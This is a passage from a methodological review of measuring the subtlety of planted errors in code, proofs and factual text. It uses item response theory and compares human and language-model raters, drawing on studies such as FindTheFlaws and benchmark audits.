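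### When a calibrated set goes out of date

Difficulty calibrations based on language models soon go out of date. The Python650 bugs that GPT-4 had missed were already too easy for comparing models like o3-mini, which was released less than two years after GPT-4.

Burkert and colleagues had similar trouble making their translation test harder. They tried 133 new sentences based on suspected weaknesses, many of them documented in 2024 and 2025. Recent models handled most of these well, including numbers, dates and idioms. The most reliable remaining difficulty was keeping track of who did what in passages about two people of the same gender. The researchers replaced 22 of the easiest sentences with harder ones of this kind, but the four strong models still scored between 4.33 and 4.51 out of 5.

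Published errors can also end up in a model's training data, so a later model may identify an error from memory rather than by detecting it. Burkert and colleagues keep their test sentences private for this reason, although they have to send the sentences to the companies whose models they test.

Detection rates for people probably change more slowly, unless the raters start using AI tools. A programmer who asks a current model to check the path function before she reads it is no longer comparable to pilot programmers who worked alone.

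Replacing old errors with harder ones makes raters' scores differ again but changes what a score means. A model that catches 50% of this year's errors may be much better than one that caught 50% of last year's. If researchers keep some of the old errors in each new version of the test, they can check how much of the change in scores comes from the models and how much from the errors.

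## How does item response theory separate the difficulty of an error from the skill of a rater?

If raters catch 40% of the planted errors in a study, either the errors were hard or the raters were weak, and the detection rate alone can't show which. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each error and the skill of each rater together, from the record of which raters caught which errors. Psychologists developed it for exams, so it calls each question an "item", which here means a planted error.

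Measuring difficulty with a raw rate has the same problem as measuring skill that way. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the difficulty of a fault in a program as the share of tests that do not trigger it. This measure depends on the set of tests, because a better set would make the same fault look easier.

### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

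P(caught) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the rater's ability, b is the error's difficulty, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. The chance of catching the error depends only on the difference between θ and b. A rater whose ability equals the error's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The novices and experts in the earlier sample-size example were therefore one unit apart.

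| Rater | Easy error (b = −1) | Medium error (b = 0.5) | Hard error (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 73% | 38% | 12% |
| θ = 1 | 88% | 62% | 27% |

The stronger rater leads by 15 percentage points on the easy and hard errors and by 24 on the medium one, but the ratio of the two raters' odds of detection is the same for all three. Raw detection rates can also rank these raters in the wrong order. If the weaker rater receives only easy errors and the stronger one only medium errors, they will detect around 73% and 62% of them, respectively.

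### Discrimination and guessing

In the Rasch model, ability helps equally with every error. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each error a discrimination, a:

P(caught) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a is high, most raters above a certain level catch the error and most below it don't. If a is low, catching the error depends little on general skill, as might be the case with a wrong date that only people who happen to know the subject will notice. For the medium error in the table, a = 2 would give the two raters detection rates of 27% and 73%, while a = 0.5 would give 44% and 56%.

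The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c, which is the chance of catching an error that is far too hard for the rater:

P(caught) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose raters have to say which of ten lines contains the error. A guess is right 10% of the time, so c = 0.1. With a = 1, this raises the weaker rater's chance on the hard error from 12% to 21%. If raters have to explain what is wrong, c is close to zero.

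The guessing floor, c, works less well when raters only accept or reject an output. Some raters reject outputs more readily than others, but c is set for each error, so it can't account for differences between raters. Without clean outputs as controls, the model will overestimate the ability of raters who reject readily.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

In one method, software starts by guessing each rater's ability and each error's difficulty. From these guesses, it calculates how many errors each rater should have caught and how many raters should have caught each error. If a rater caught more errors than expected, the software raises its estimate of that rater's ability. If more raters than expected caught an error, it lowers its estimate of that error's difficulty. It repeats these steps until the expected counts match the actual counts. For the Rasch model, this gives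 the estimates that make the observed results most probable.

A rater who catches every error has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits the results better. Researchers often solve this with a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) uses priors in a Rasch model of fingerprint examiners, whose job resembles checking for errors. It counts correct matches and exclusions as successes and false ones as failures, and estimates the examiners' proficiency separately from the difficulty of the comparisons. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the same kind of model to AI agents that attempt programming tasks.

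The zero point of the scale is a convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the results fit both sets of values equally well. Some researchers set the average rater's ability to zero, and others set the average difficulty to zero. A difficulty of 0.5 may therefore describe a much easier error in a study of students than in a study of professionals. In the two-parameter model, the size of a unit is also a convention, because doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

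### How precisely a set of errors measures ability

In the Rasch model, an error that a rater catches with probability p contributes p(1 − p) units of information about that rater's ability. As Lee (2026) explains in *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, the information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

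If a rater has a 50% chance of catching each of 40 errors, her judgments provide 40 × 0.25 = 10 units of information about her skill, for a standard error of about 0.32. If her chance is 95%, they provide only 1.9 units, for a standard error of about 0.73, and she would need to judge about 210 such errors to bring it down to 0.32.

This matters when comparing two raters whose estimated skills are one unit apart. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.32, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.45, so the gap would probably be noticeable. If each has a standard error of 0.73, the standard error of the difference is about as large as the gap.

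The same set of errors can measure one rater's ability more precisely than another's. If all 40 errors have a difficulty of 0, they measure an ability of 0 to within about ±0.32, but an ability of 3 only to within about ±0.74.

In the two-parameter model, the information an error gives about a rater's skill is a²p(1 − p), where a is the error's discrimination and p is the probability that the rater catches it. An error with a = 2 that a rater catches half the time gives as much information as four such errors with a = 1. But Lee shows that doubling the discrimination of every item on a test increases the information about people in the middle of the skill range and reduces it for people at the edges. A study with both novices and experts may therefore need to include some errors that discriminate less sharply, or a wider spread of difficulties.

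### Linking groups with anchor errors

Few people can review 100 programs at fifty minutes each, so researchers usually divide the errors among groups of raters. Item response theory can handle the missing ratings if the groups review some of the same errors. One way to create this overlap is to include anchor errors, which every group reviews.

Suppose novices review one set of errors and experts review another, and each group catches 50% of its own set. Both groups also review the same ten anchor errors, of which novices catch 38% and experts 62%. If the errors within each set are about equally hard, the researcher can put both sets on one scale:

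1. The anchors show that the experts are one unit abler. She sets the novices' ability to 0 and the experts' to 1.
2. Novices caught half of their set, so its difficulty is 0.
3. Experts caught half of theirs, so its difficulty is 1.
4. A novice would therefore catch about 27% of the experts' errors.

Without the anchors, the two sets would have looked equally hard.

Any mistake in the link shifts all the difficulty estimates in one set relative to the other. With ten raters per group, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 0.29 if there are ten anchors and about 0.53 if there are three. The larger figure is more than half the gap in the example. The anchors also have to measure the same thing in both groups. If an anchor were a bug in a library that only the experts use, the experts would seem better at catching other errors than they are, and their own set would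 therefore seem too hard.

Search engine researchers have used shared questions in a similar way. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rank the documents found for each search query. The resulting scores were not comparable across queries, so a document with the top score for one query might be worse than a document with a middling score for another. To fix this, the model also answered the same five yes/no questions about the documents, such as whether a document directly answers the query. Using these answers to put the scores on a common scale raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

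### Recovering rankings from incomplete data

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tests how much these gaps matter by simulating systems of known ability, hiding some of their results, and ranking them by average score and by the two-parameter model. In a simulation of eight invented security products, some had faced mostly easy attacks and others mostly hard ones, and a third of the product-attack combinations were missing. Rankings by average score had a correlation of 0.809 with the true order, while the two-parameter model recovered the order perfectly.

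Across 150 combinations of missing data and spread in difficulty, the lowest correlation was 0.24 for simple averages and 0.993 for the two-parameter model. Averages did much better when data were missing at random, with a lowest correlation of 0.77. A researcher who can't fit a statistical model can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by assigning errors to raters at random.

The near-perfect results for item response theory are a best case. Kang fitted the same two-parameter model that he used to generate the data, which he acknowledges favours the method. Each simulated system also had at least 100 attempts at every item it faced, whereas a person can look for a given planted error only once without having seen the text before. The simulations also required at least two items per system and three systems per item, and real studies with noisier data will need much more overlap.

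### Strict graders and short time limits

Someone usually has to decide whether a rater's comment identifies the planted error, and some graders are stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, can include this as an extra term:

P(caught) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − g)))

Here g is the strictness of the grader. If a rater has an ability of 1 and an error has a difficulty of 0.5, the rater has a 62% chance of getting credit from an average grader (g = 0) and a 50% chance from a strict one (g = 0.5). Without g, raters who happened to get strict graders would look less able. To estimate g, researchers need several graders to assess some of the same comments, or at least comments by the same raters.

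Researchers can add terms for other conditions, such as a time limit, but each term shifts the odds by the same factor for every rater and every error. A shorter time limit may not have such a uniform effect, since it could hurt a rater who needs to trace a calculation and make no difference to one who lacks the knowledge to start.

The standard model also assumes that all graders are equally consistent, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their version lets consistency vary between graders and change during a session, as it might when graders learn or get tired. It also lets a judgment depend on the previous case. These additions are realistic, but the researcher must estimate more values from the same data.

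### Working with few raters

Exam developers pilot their questions on hundreds or thousands of people, but studies of planted errors rarely have that many raters. The table shows how precisely a pilot measures the difficulty of one error that raters catch half the time, assuming their abilities are already known and each review takes fifty minutes.

| Raters per error | Standard error of difficulty | 95% range for the detection rate | Reviewing time per error |
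|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 15–85% | 4 hours |
| 10 | 0.63 | 22–78% | 8 hours |
| 20 | 0.45 | 29–71% | 17 hours |
| 100 | 0.20 | 40–60% | 83 hours |

Five or ten raters can estimate the difficulty of a single error only very imprecisely, but they can estimate the average difficulty of a group of errors better. If five raters look at each of 20 security bugs, the average difficulty of those bugs has a standard error of about 0.2. A small study can therefore compare types of errors even if it can't rank the errors within each type.

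Small studies should also use a simple model. With 20 raters and 60 errors, the Rasch model has 79 values to estimate once the zero point is set. The two-parameter model adds about 60 more, and a separate guessing floor for each error would add another 60. Researchers can avoid estimating the guessing floors by setting them from the task design, such as 10% when raters choose among ten lines.

With only a few raters, researchers can compare those raters but can't say much about raters in general. In an example with five raters and 30 subjects, Mignemi and colleagues recommend estimating each rater's characteristics separately rather than estimating how those characteristics are distributed in the wider population.

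### Language models as pilot raters

A panel of language models can read hundreds of planted errors in the time a person takes to review one. Such a panel is a natural choice when the critics in the final study are also language models. For a study with human raters, the panel helps only if models and people find the same errors hard, and the evidence for that is poor.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 models 1,053 multiple-choice questions that school students or learners of English had already answered. They checked whether each model gave the right answer a higher probability on questions that people found easier. The correlations were highest for the easiest level of English reading questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Even at 0.56, the model's probabilities accounted for only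 about 31% of the variation in difficulty for people. The correlation was negative for some history questions for 9- and 10-year-olds, meaning that models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that children found harder.

Larger models did not have clearly better correlations. The researchers also used the human answers to adjust how confident each model was, so the results show the models at their best. The researchers advise against using models to pilot exams without further training.

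Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied judges rather than test takers in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. Eight people and 17 small language models had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on four qualities. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group, then measured how far the ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. They call the average distance "residual hardness". A high value means that judges gave unexpected ratings even after accounting for the summary's quality and the judges' strictness.

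People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were better, with a rank correlation of 0.371, but hardly agreed about which ratings were hard in this sense, with a correlation of 0.089. When the researchers compared only the three human experts with the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the one for hardness was still only 0.092.

The largest mismatch between models and people was in judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, the task most like looking for factual errors. Of these judgments, 75% were hard for the models and 51% were hard for the people. For coherence, or how well the parts of a summary fit together, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the people.

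Cong and colleagues warn that residual hardness is not item difficulty in the usual sense, and it may partly reflect a poor fit of the statistical model. With only eight people, some of the disagreement could also be due to chance. Neither study used planted errors, and both tested fairly small or old models. Newer models might not be better pilot raters, because a panel that catches nearly everything can't be used to tell which errors are hard for people. A researcher using a panel could first have people review a random sample of the errors and check that they and the panel rank the errors' difficulty in the same order.

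### Finding invalid errors by how well they fit

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that under the Rasch model, success on one item should never be negatively correlated with success on another item or with the total score. If the raters who catch one planted error tend to catch fewer of the others, the planted change may not be an error.

The harmless edit from the first section removed a call to `abspath` that did nothing. Skilled raters will ignore the edit, while less skilled ones may report it as a bug. This pattern will show up only if the researcher's measure of skill penalizes false alarms.

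Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong answer keys in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 language models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and estimated each model's ability. After removing uninformative items, they fitted two curves to each remaining item. On one curve, the chance of agreeing with the official answer approaches 100% as ability rises, and on the other it falls towards zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models agree with the official answer less often, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

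Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabeled, not counting items whose answer was a matter of opinion. Among all 874 items for which the falling curve fitted better, 81% were either mislabeled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgments of whether the labels were right. It was also one of the 114 models on the panel, and although removing it hardly changed the ranking, it may still share mistakes with the other strong models.

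The method needs a fairly large panel of models. The table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabeled when Land and Bikel used fewer.

| Models in the panel | Mislabeled among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Studies in which people judge fifty-minute code reviews will often have a number of raters closer to those in the bottom rows, and each person won't judge thousands of items. A study with seven human raters will probably get worse results than these.

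A suspicious item can still be valid. The falling curve fitted better for six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, even though the researchers had assumed their labels were correct. Weaker models seemed to guess, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. A very subtle planted error could produce the same pattern if skilled raters know a rule that seems to justify the faulty step. Researchers who automatically deleted every suspicious error would therefore lose some of their subtlest ones, so an expert should check each one first.

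One of the seven benchmarks, RM-Bench, comes close to a planted-error study. In its chat section, a language model inserted factual errors into good answers, people checked the results, and the models being tested then had to choose the better of two answers. Land and Bikel's method flagged 15% of the easy pairs, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones. A flagged pair doesn't necessarily contain an invalid error, because some pairs set a short correct answer against a detailed flawed one, and a judge could reasonably prefer the detailed answer despite the error.

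This is still only part of the method, because the raters were all language models and chose between answers instead of looking for an error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also uses material with known flaws, 210 short answers written to include or omit particular points, but it examines an older set of exam statistics. No known study fits an item response model to people's judgments of planted errors, though one may exist.

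### When the assumptions fail

All the models above assume that raters differ in one underlying skill. Suppose one rater catches 80% of security bugs and 20% of statistical mistakes, and another does the reverse. If the study has equal numbers of both kinds of error, the Rasch model will give the two raters the same ability and wrongly predict that both raters catch 50% of each kind.

A rater's skill can vary with the material. In *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025), raters were most capable with essays about family and least capable with essays about sport, though individuals had different strengths. A researcher can estimate a rater's ability separately for each kind of error, but needs enough errors of each kind.

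A more skilled rater should also have a better chance of catching each error, an assumption that *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) calls monotonicity. The assumption could fail if experts skim a familiar-looking step that novices check line by line.

Item response models also assume that judgments are independent once ability and difficulty are taken into account. Planted errors can break this assumption. A rater who finds one error in a program may stop looking for a second. One who has just learned to watch for `abspath` will spot the same trick next time, and errors by the same tamperer may share a style. Language models aren't fully independent of each other either, because many learn from the same data. Land and Bikel left out models with nearly identical patterns of answers, but say their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

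When judgments depend on one another, the standard errors come out too small. Suppose four tamperers planted ten errors each, and a rater's results on errors by the same tamperer have a correlation of 0.1 after accounting for ability and difficulty. By the earlier formula for bugs from the same tamperer, the 40 errors give as much information as about 21 independent ones. If the rater catches half of them, the standard error of her ability is about 0.44, rather than the 0.32 we would get by treating all 40 as independent.

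Researchers can prevent some of this by planting one error per output and giving each rater a different random order. They can test for the rest by checking whether results on pairs of errors are still correlated after accounting for ability and difficulty. When Schmidt and colleagues accounted for both in their five yes/no questions, the average correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.12. With only ten or twenty raters, though, the correlations are so uncertain that the check will catch only severe problems.

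## Can subtlety be compared across code, mathematics and factual answers?

Researchers can compare subtlety across domains only for a stated group of raters, meaning the people or models who look for the errors, and only if some of those raters work in more than one domain. Properties of the errors, such as the share of inputs that expose a bug, can be used to rank errors within a domain but have no common unit across domains. Raters' performance can be measured in common units, such as percentages or minutes, but it also depends on the raters' ability.

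### Measures taken from the error

In code, a researcher can measure a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that do not trigger it, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* does. Suppose the binary search from earlier is tested with one search for each of the seven numbers in its list. Starting `lo` at 1 instead of 0 makes one search fail, for a difficulty of 0.86. Changing `lo <= hi` to `lo < hi` makes four fail, for a difficulty of 0.43, but readers would probably find this second fault harder to spot.

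Such mismatches arise partly because a test has to reach the altered line, whereas a reader sees every line. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls a mutant trivial if any input that runs the changed code exposes it. A trivial mutant in code that runs for one input in a thousand has a difficulty of 0.999, though it may be obvious to a reader. Counting only the inputs that reach the altered line would remove this distortion.

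The researcher also has to record the share of inputs a bug affects, not just whether the tests caught it. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), tests that each used 150 to 400 inputs caught a given mutant either essentially every time or never. With 300 random inputs, a bug that affects 50% of inputs and one that affects 5% are both almost certain to be caught, and even one that affects 1% has a 95% chance of being caught.

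One possible measure of an error's subtlety in a proof is the distance from the faulty step to the first visible contradiction. In the earlier problem about the square, the distance is one line if the later lines are unchanged and three if they are reworked. But some errors, such as the dropped condition in the proof about n³ − n, never lead to a contradiction.

Recording the faulty step is easy when software plants the error. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a program generated 500 mathematics problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of a chosen step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1. This produced 900 flawed solutions with the position of each error recorded. But in solutions this short, the distance between the error and a visible contradiction can't vary much. In a longer proof, someone has to decide where the contradiction becomes visible.

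Distance also leaves out the knowledge a reader needs to reject the step. A researcher can test part of this by showing some checkers the correct solution. If a checker finds an error only with that solution in view, its main difficulty was probably solving the problem. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the mistake in students' solutions with no help, with the correct solution, or with a correct solution rewritten to resemble the student's. The models, now at least a year old, struggled even when given a correct solution.

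### Grading factual errors by what exposes them

A natural way to grade the subtlety of a factual error is by what a reader has to know, besides the text, to spot it. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) graded errors this way in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They replaced names, numbers, dates, units and other words in articles from Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, and then sorted the resulting errors by hand.

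| Level | What exposes the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surrounding text | A group's stores "decreased" from 306 to 693 |
| 2 | The text and knowledge of the world | A banker who worked for President Trump becomes President Obama's banker |
| 3 | Hard to detect even with such knowledge | A research firm's figure of 24% becomes 31% |

They kept two other groups separate: 30 edits that created no factual error, and 75 that a reader could spot from bad grammar or the new word alone, such as a financial period running "from April to April".

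Most of the errors were at level 2. Iwamoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the articles without access to outside sources. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 52 out of 100. Both GPT-5.4 and a small model the researchers had trained for the task did best at level 1 and much worse at level 2, so the order of these two levels matches how hard the errors were for them.

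Errors within a level still varied a lot in how hard they were to detect. Both models did relatively well on wrong units and misplaced zeros even at level 2, probably because these errors tend to produce absurd values. For example, a reader who doesn't know the height of the tallest giraffe can still reject 5.7 kilometres. In a second test on Wikinews articles, GPT-5.4 scored 70 on errors that changed the number of digits and 34 on wrong dates.

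The levels also depend on the reader and the tools they have. The error about the banker is level 2 only for someone who knows whose banker she was. Someone who can look up the research firm's report may find the level 3 error in a minute, while a level 1 contradiction between distant pages could take an hour to notice.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedErrBench*, graded difficulty more broadly. They planted errors in clinical notes in English, Chinese and Arabic, and labeled each case easy, medium or hard based on how clear the clinical signs were, how rare or complex the condition was, how many reasoning steps the case required, and how long and ambiguous the text was. Language researchers who had studied the clinicians' list of error types made the first annotations, and two clinicians reviewed them.

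| Language | Hard cases | GPT-4o | Doubao-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65% | 60% | 78% |
| Chinese | 23% | 63% | 75% |
| Arabic | 16% | 68% | 67% |

The last two columns show how often each model correctly judged whether a note contained an error, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o did worst in English, which had the most hard cases, but Doubao-1.5, a Chinese model, did best in English. The models' skills in each language may explain this difference, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels are right.

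A more direct check would compare detection rates for easy, medium and hard cases in the same language. Ma and colleagues instead varied the difficulty of the worked examples in the prompt. Doubao-1.5 generally did best with medium examples and Gemini 2.0 Flash with hard ones. These results are about how models use examples, not how subtle the tested errors are. The difficulty labels also describe the whole case rather than the planted error, so a rare disease can make a case hard even if the error is obvious.

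The idea behind the three levels could apply to other domains. A mismatch between 3x and 6x in neighbouring lines of a proof would be at level 1. The swap of `realpath` for `abspath` would be at level 2, because a reader has to know how the two functions treat links. A proof that misquotes a theorem from an obscure paper would be at level 3. A researcher could then choose errors that require similar kinds of information to detect in each domain, but couldn't assume that raters would find them equally often.

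### Measures taken from those who look

Four measures of raters' performance could apply to any domain:

| Measure | What the researcher records | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at a fixed time | Share of raters who identify the error within, say, ten minutes | 100 minutes of reviewing per error with ten raters |
| Time to detection | Minutes until half the raters have identified it | Longer sessions and a time for every report |
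| Weakest successful model | The least able model that usually identifies it | Low, even with ten attempts by each of five models |
| Expert–novice gap | Experts' detection rate minus novices' | Two groups of raters, one of them hard to recruit |

The detection rate is the simplest measure, but changing the time limit can reverse the order of two errors. Suppose a bug depends on how `abspath` treats links. The 30% of raters who know this behavior spot the bug within two minutes, and the rest never do. Every rater finds a calculation slip deep in a proof, but only after twelve to eighteen minutes. A ten-minute limit gives detection rates of 30% for the bug and 0% for the slip, while a twenty-minute limit gives 30% and 100%.

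Time to detection can also mislead in the same example. Raters who find the bug do so within two minutes, so averaging only their times makes the bug look easy to find. Most raters never find it, so there is no median time across all raters. Researchers should report how many raters never found an error alongside any average time. Reading speed also affects detection time, since a rater may need longer to read a page of proof than a page of code, whatever errors they contain.

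Finding the weakest successful model requires an agreed order of models from weak to strong, but that order can change with the subject and goes out of date as developers withdraw old models. The result may also be a poor guide to what human raters find hard, because the earlier comparisons of people and models found at best a modest match between the errors that are difficult for each.

The expert–novice gap measures how much expertise helps people catch an error, not how subtle the error is. The gap is close to zero both for errors that everyone catches and for errors that no one catches. It is also imprecise for a single error, with a standard error of 22 percentage points when ten experts and ten novices each have about a 50% chance of catching it. And "expert" can mean a programmer with five years' experience in one domain and a chemist with a PhD in another, so equal gaps needn't reflect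 equal amounts of knowledge.

### Why equal detection rates do not mean equal subtlety

Suppose one group of raters catches 60% of the errors planted in programs, and another group catches 60% of those planted in proofs. If the code raters are one unit more able on the item response theory scale, the code errors are one unit harder. Assuming the errors within each set are about equally hard, the proof raters would catch about 36% of the code errors, and the code raters would catch about 80% of the proof errors.

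The researcher can estimate that one-unit difference only if some raters have judged both programs and proofs. Otherwise, she could add one unit to the ability of every code rater and to the difficulty of every code error without changing the model's predictions, so she couldn't tell from the data whether code errors or proof errors are subtler. Anchor errors don't remove this requirement, because a bug can link the two groups only if the proof raters also look for it.

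Using the same raters across domains shows which errors are harder to catch only for people like those raters. If they catch 70% of the proof errors and 50% of the code errors, the model will place the code errors about 0.85 units higher. But the same result would appear if the raters were simply better at checking proofs. Mathematicians who program in their spare time might find the code errors harder, while professional programmers who once studied mathematics might find the opposite, and both results could be correct for the group tested.

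### The same models on five datasets

Recchia and colleagues tested the same five models, from 2024 and early 2025, on all five *FindTheFlaws* datasets. One dataset, CELS, contains arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The table shows the percentage of flawed items in which each model identified the recorded error.

| Material | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | o3-mini | Baseline |
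|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers (Adversarial MedQA) | 36 | 54 | 30 | 5 | 66 | 34 |
| Science solutions (GPQA Diamond Plus) | 53 | 65 | 41 | 31 | 62 | 74* |
| Mathematical solutions (Modified TheoremQA) | 58 | 64 | 52 | 48 | 75 | 93* |
| Explanations of code with a wrong verdict (Python650) | 54 | 61 | 45 | 33 | 60 | 60 |
| Explanations of code with a right verdict (Python650) | 17 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 24 | 26 |
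| Law (CELS) | 80 | 82 | 54 | 35 | 46 | 59 |
| Lojban (CELS) | 55 | 62 | 53 | 35 | 72 | 87 |
| Surgery (CELS) | 77 | 82 | 75 | 45 | 82 | 85 |

Most baselines come from a single expert in the field, but the surgery baseline is the majority view of three clinicians. The two marked with asterisks are the earlier figures for a language model, rather than a human, that saw both the correct and the flawed solution.

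The order of difficulty changes with the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on law than on any other domain, while o3-mini scored lower on law than on anything except the explanations with a right verdict. There are only ten law questions, so o3-mini's 95% confidence interval is wide (27% to 65%), but it does not overlap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (73% to 87%). Law would therefore rank near the top for subtlety by o3-mini's scores and at the bottom by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

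The table can't show which domain has the subtlest errors, because the researchers chose the material for each domain differently. They selected most of the medical questions because GPT-4 had answered them wrongly, and they had experts make many of the science errors subtler. They did neither for the mathematics. The code rows measure flaws in explanations rather than bugs in programs, because the dataset doesn't record what each bug was.

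The rules for earning credit also differed. In science and mathematics, a model had to identify the first error in a whole solution. In CELS, it judged each sentence separately, and the researchers left out sentences that the expert reviewers disagreed on. This exclusion probably removed some of the most debatable errors and raised the scores. In every case, a Claude model decided whether the description of an error matched the record, and it may have favoured some styles of explanation.

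The baselines vary partly because experts agree more in some fields than in others. Two programmers who independently judged the same program agreed 97% of the time on whether it was correct. Two clinicians agreed on only 52% of the medical questions kept for the main results. A clinician who prefers a different answer will often describe a different error, so the 34% baseline doesn't mean that two thirds of the medical errors were too subtle for doctors, or that o3-mini, at 66%, is twice as good as a doctor at finding them.

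Models may also object more readily in one domain than in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 79% of the flawed medical answers and 92% of the flawed science solutions, which makes the science errors look easier. But it also rejected 5% of the correct medical answers and 42% of the correct science solutions. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes with a measure called d′:

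d′ = z(share of flawed items rejected) − z(share of correct items rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The result is about 2.5 for medicine and 1.6 for science. By this measure, the model was better at distinguishing flawed from correct work in medicine, even though it rejected a larger share of the flawed work in science.

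### Designing a fair comparison

A study of code and proofs could start with ten people who are competent in both, each judging 20 errors per domain along with clean controls. Raters who know only one domain can join later, since the shared raters link their results. If the errors' difficulty and the raters' relative strengths in the two domains each vary by about one unit, the estimated difference in difficulty between the domains has a standard error of about 0.5 units. A difference of one unit would be just detectable, and detecting smaller ones would usually require more errors and more raters. Language models are easier to use as shared raters because each can attempt every item.

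The outputs should take about the same time to read. A researcher can time people reading error-free outputs, choose programs and proofs that take about five minutes, and allow ten minutes to check each. Matching word counts won't work, because 300 words of proof may take longer to read than 300 words of code. The rules about tools matter just as much. If programmers can run the code but people checking facts can't search the web, the comparison will include a difference unrelated to the errors.

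Changes in length and instructions can have large effects even within one domain. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) tested three models on 547 defects planted in class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a piece of software and how they relate. The models caught more defects in one set of smaller, more regular diagrams. The overall detection rate was 78% with one prompt and 87% with another, while the weakest model caught 73% of defects and the strongest 87%. Researchers who compare domains using a different prompt for each could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a difference in subtlety.

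All the errors should also meet the same minimum severity, such as being serious enough that a user who relied on the output would reach a wrong conclusion or take a harmful action. Otherwise, the researcher might compare security holes with wrong birth dates, and raters may notice a wrong birth date but not bother to report it. Experts in each domain can apply the same written definition, although they will have to judge what counts as harmful in their own field.

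Finally, the researcher should report detection rates and false alarms for each domain alongside any pooled figure. If each row of the *FindTheFlaws* table counts equally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini both average 61%, even though they differ by 36 points in law. Without law, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 58% and o3-mini averages 63%, so the comparison depends on which domains are included.

### The case against a single scale

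Even with a careful design, using a single scale for subtlety may be a mistake, because checking code, proofs and facts takes different skills. A programmer imagines what happens when the code runs, a mathematician asks whether each step follows, and a fact-checker must know which claims to doubt and where to check them. If people who are good at one task are often poor at another, how much harder errors are to find in one domain than in another depends on who is checking.

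Researchers can use shared raters to test this objection. If the raters who are best at finding code errors are also best at finding proof errors, a common scale is a reasonable summary. If the two abilities are only weakly related, researchers should estimate them separately. Measuring this relationship takes more raters than linking the domains does. With ten raters, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with no relationship or a very strong one.

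Many practical questions can be answered without a common scale of subtlety. A company that wants to know where its reviewers let the most errors through can compare their detection rates under normal working conditions. If they miss 40% of the errors in both code and factual answers, that is the right figure to use, even if the code reviewers are more skilled and the errors in code are harder to find. The company would need a common scale only to predict what would happen if it moved reviewers from one kind of work to the other, and it could test this more directly by having a few of them try.

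## Do planted errors predict how well natural errors are caught?

A set of planted errors can give researchers the wrong detection rate for natural errors, the wrong ranking of critics, or both. Suppose three critics search for the same planted errors and then for natural ones. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Critic | Planted errors | Natural errors, case 1 | Natural errors, case 2 | Natural errors, case 3 |
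|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 80% | 50% |

In case 1, the planted errors identify the best critic but make all three look much better than they are. In case 2, the average of 70% is right, but a company that trusted the planted errors would choose the worst critic. In case 3, both the rates and the order are wrong. A company needs the right order to choose between critics and the right rate to estimate how many errors will reach its users.

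### Bugs that a rater had already caught

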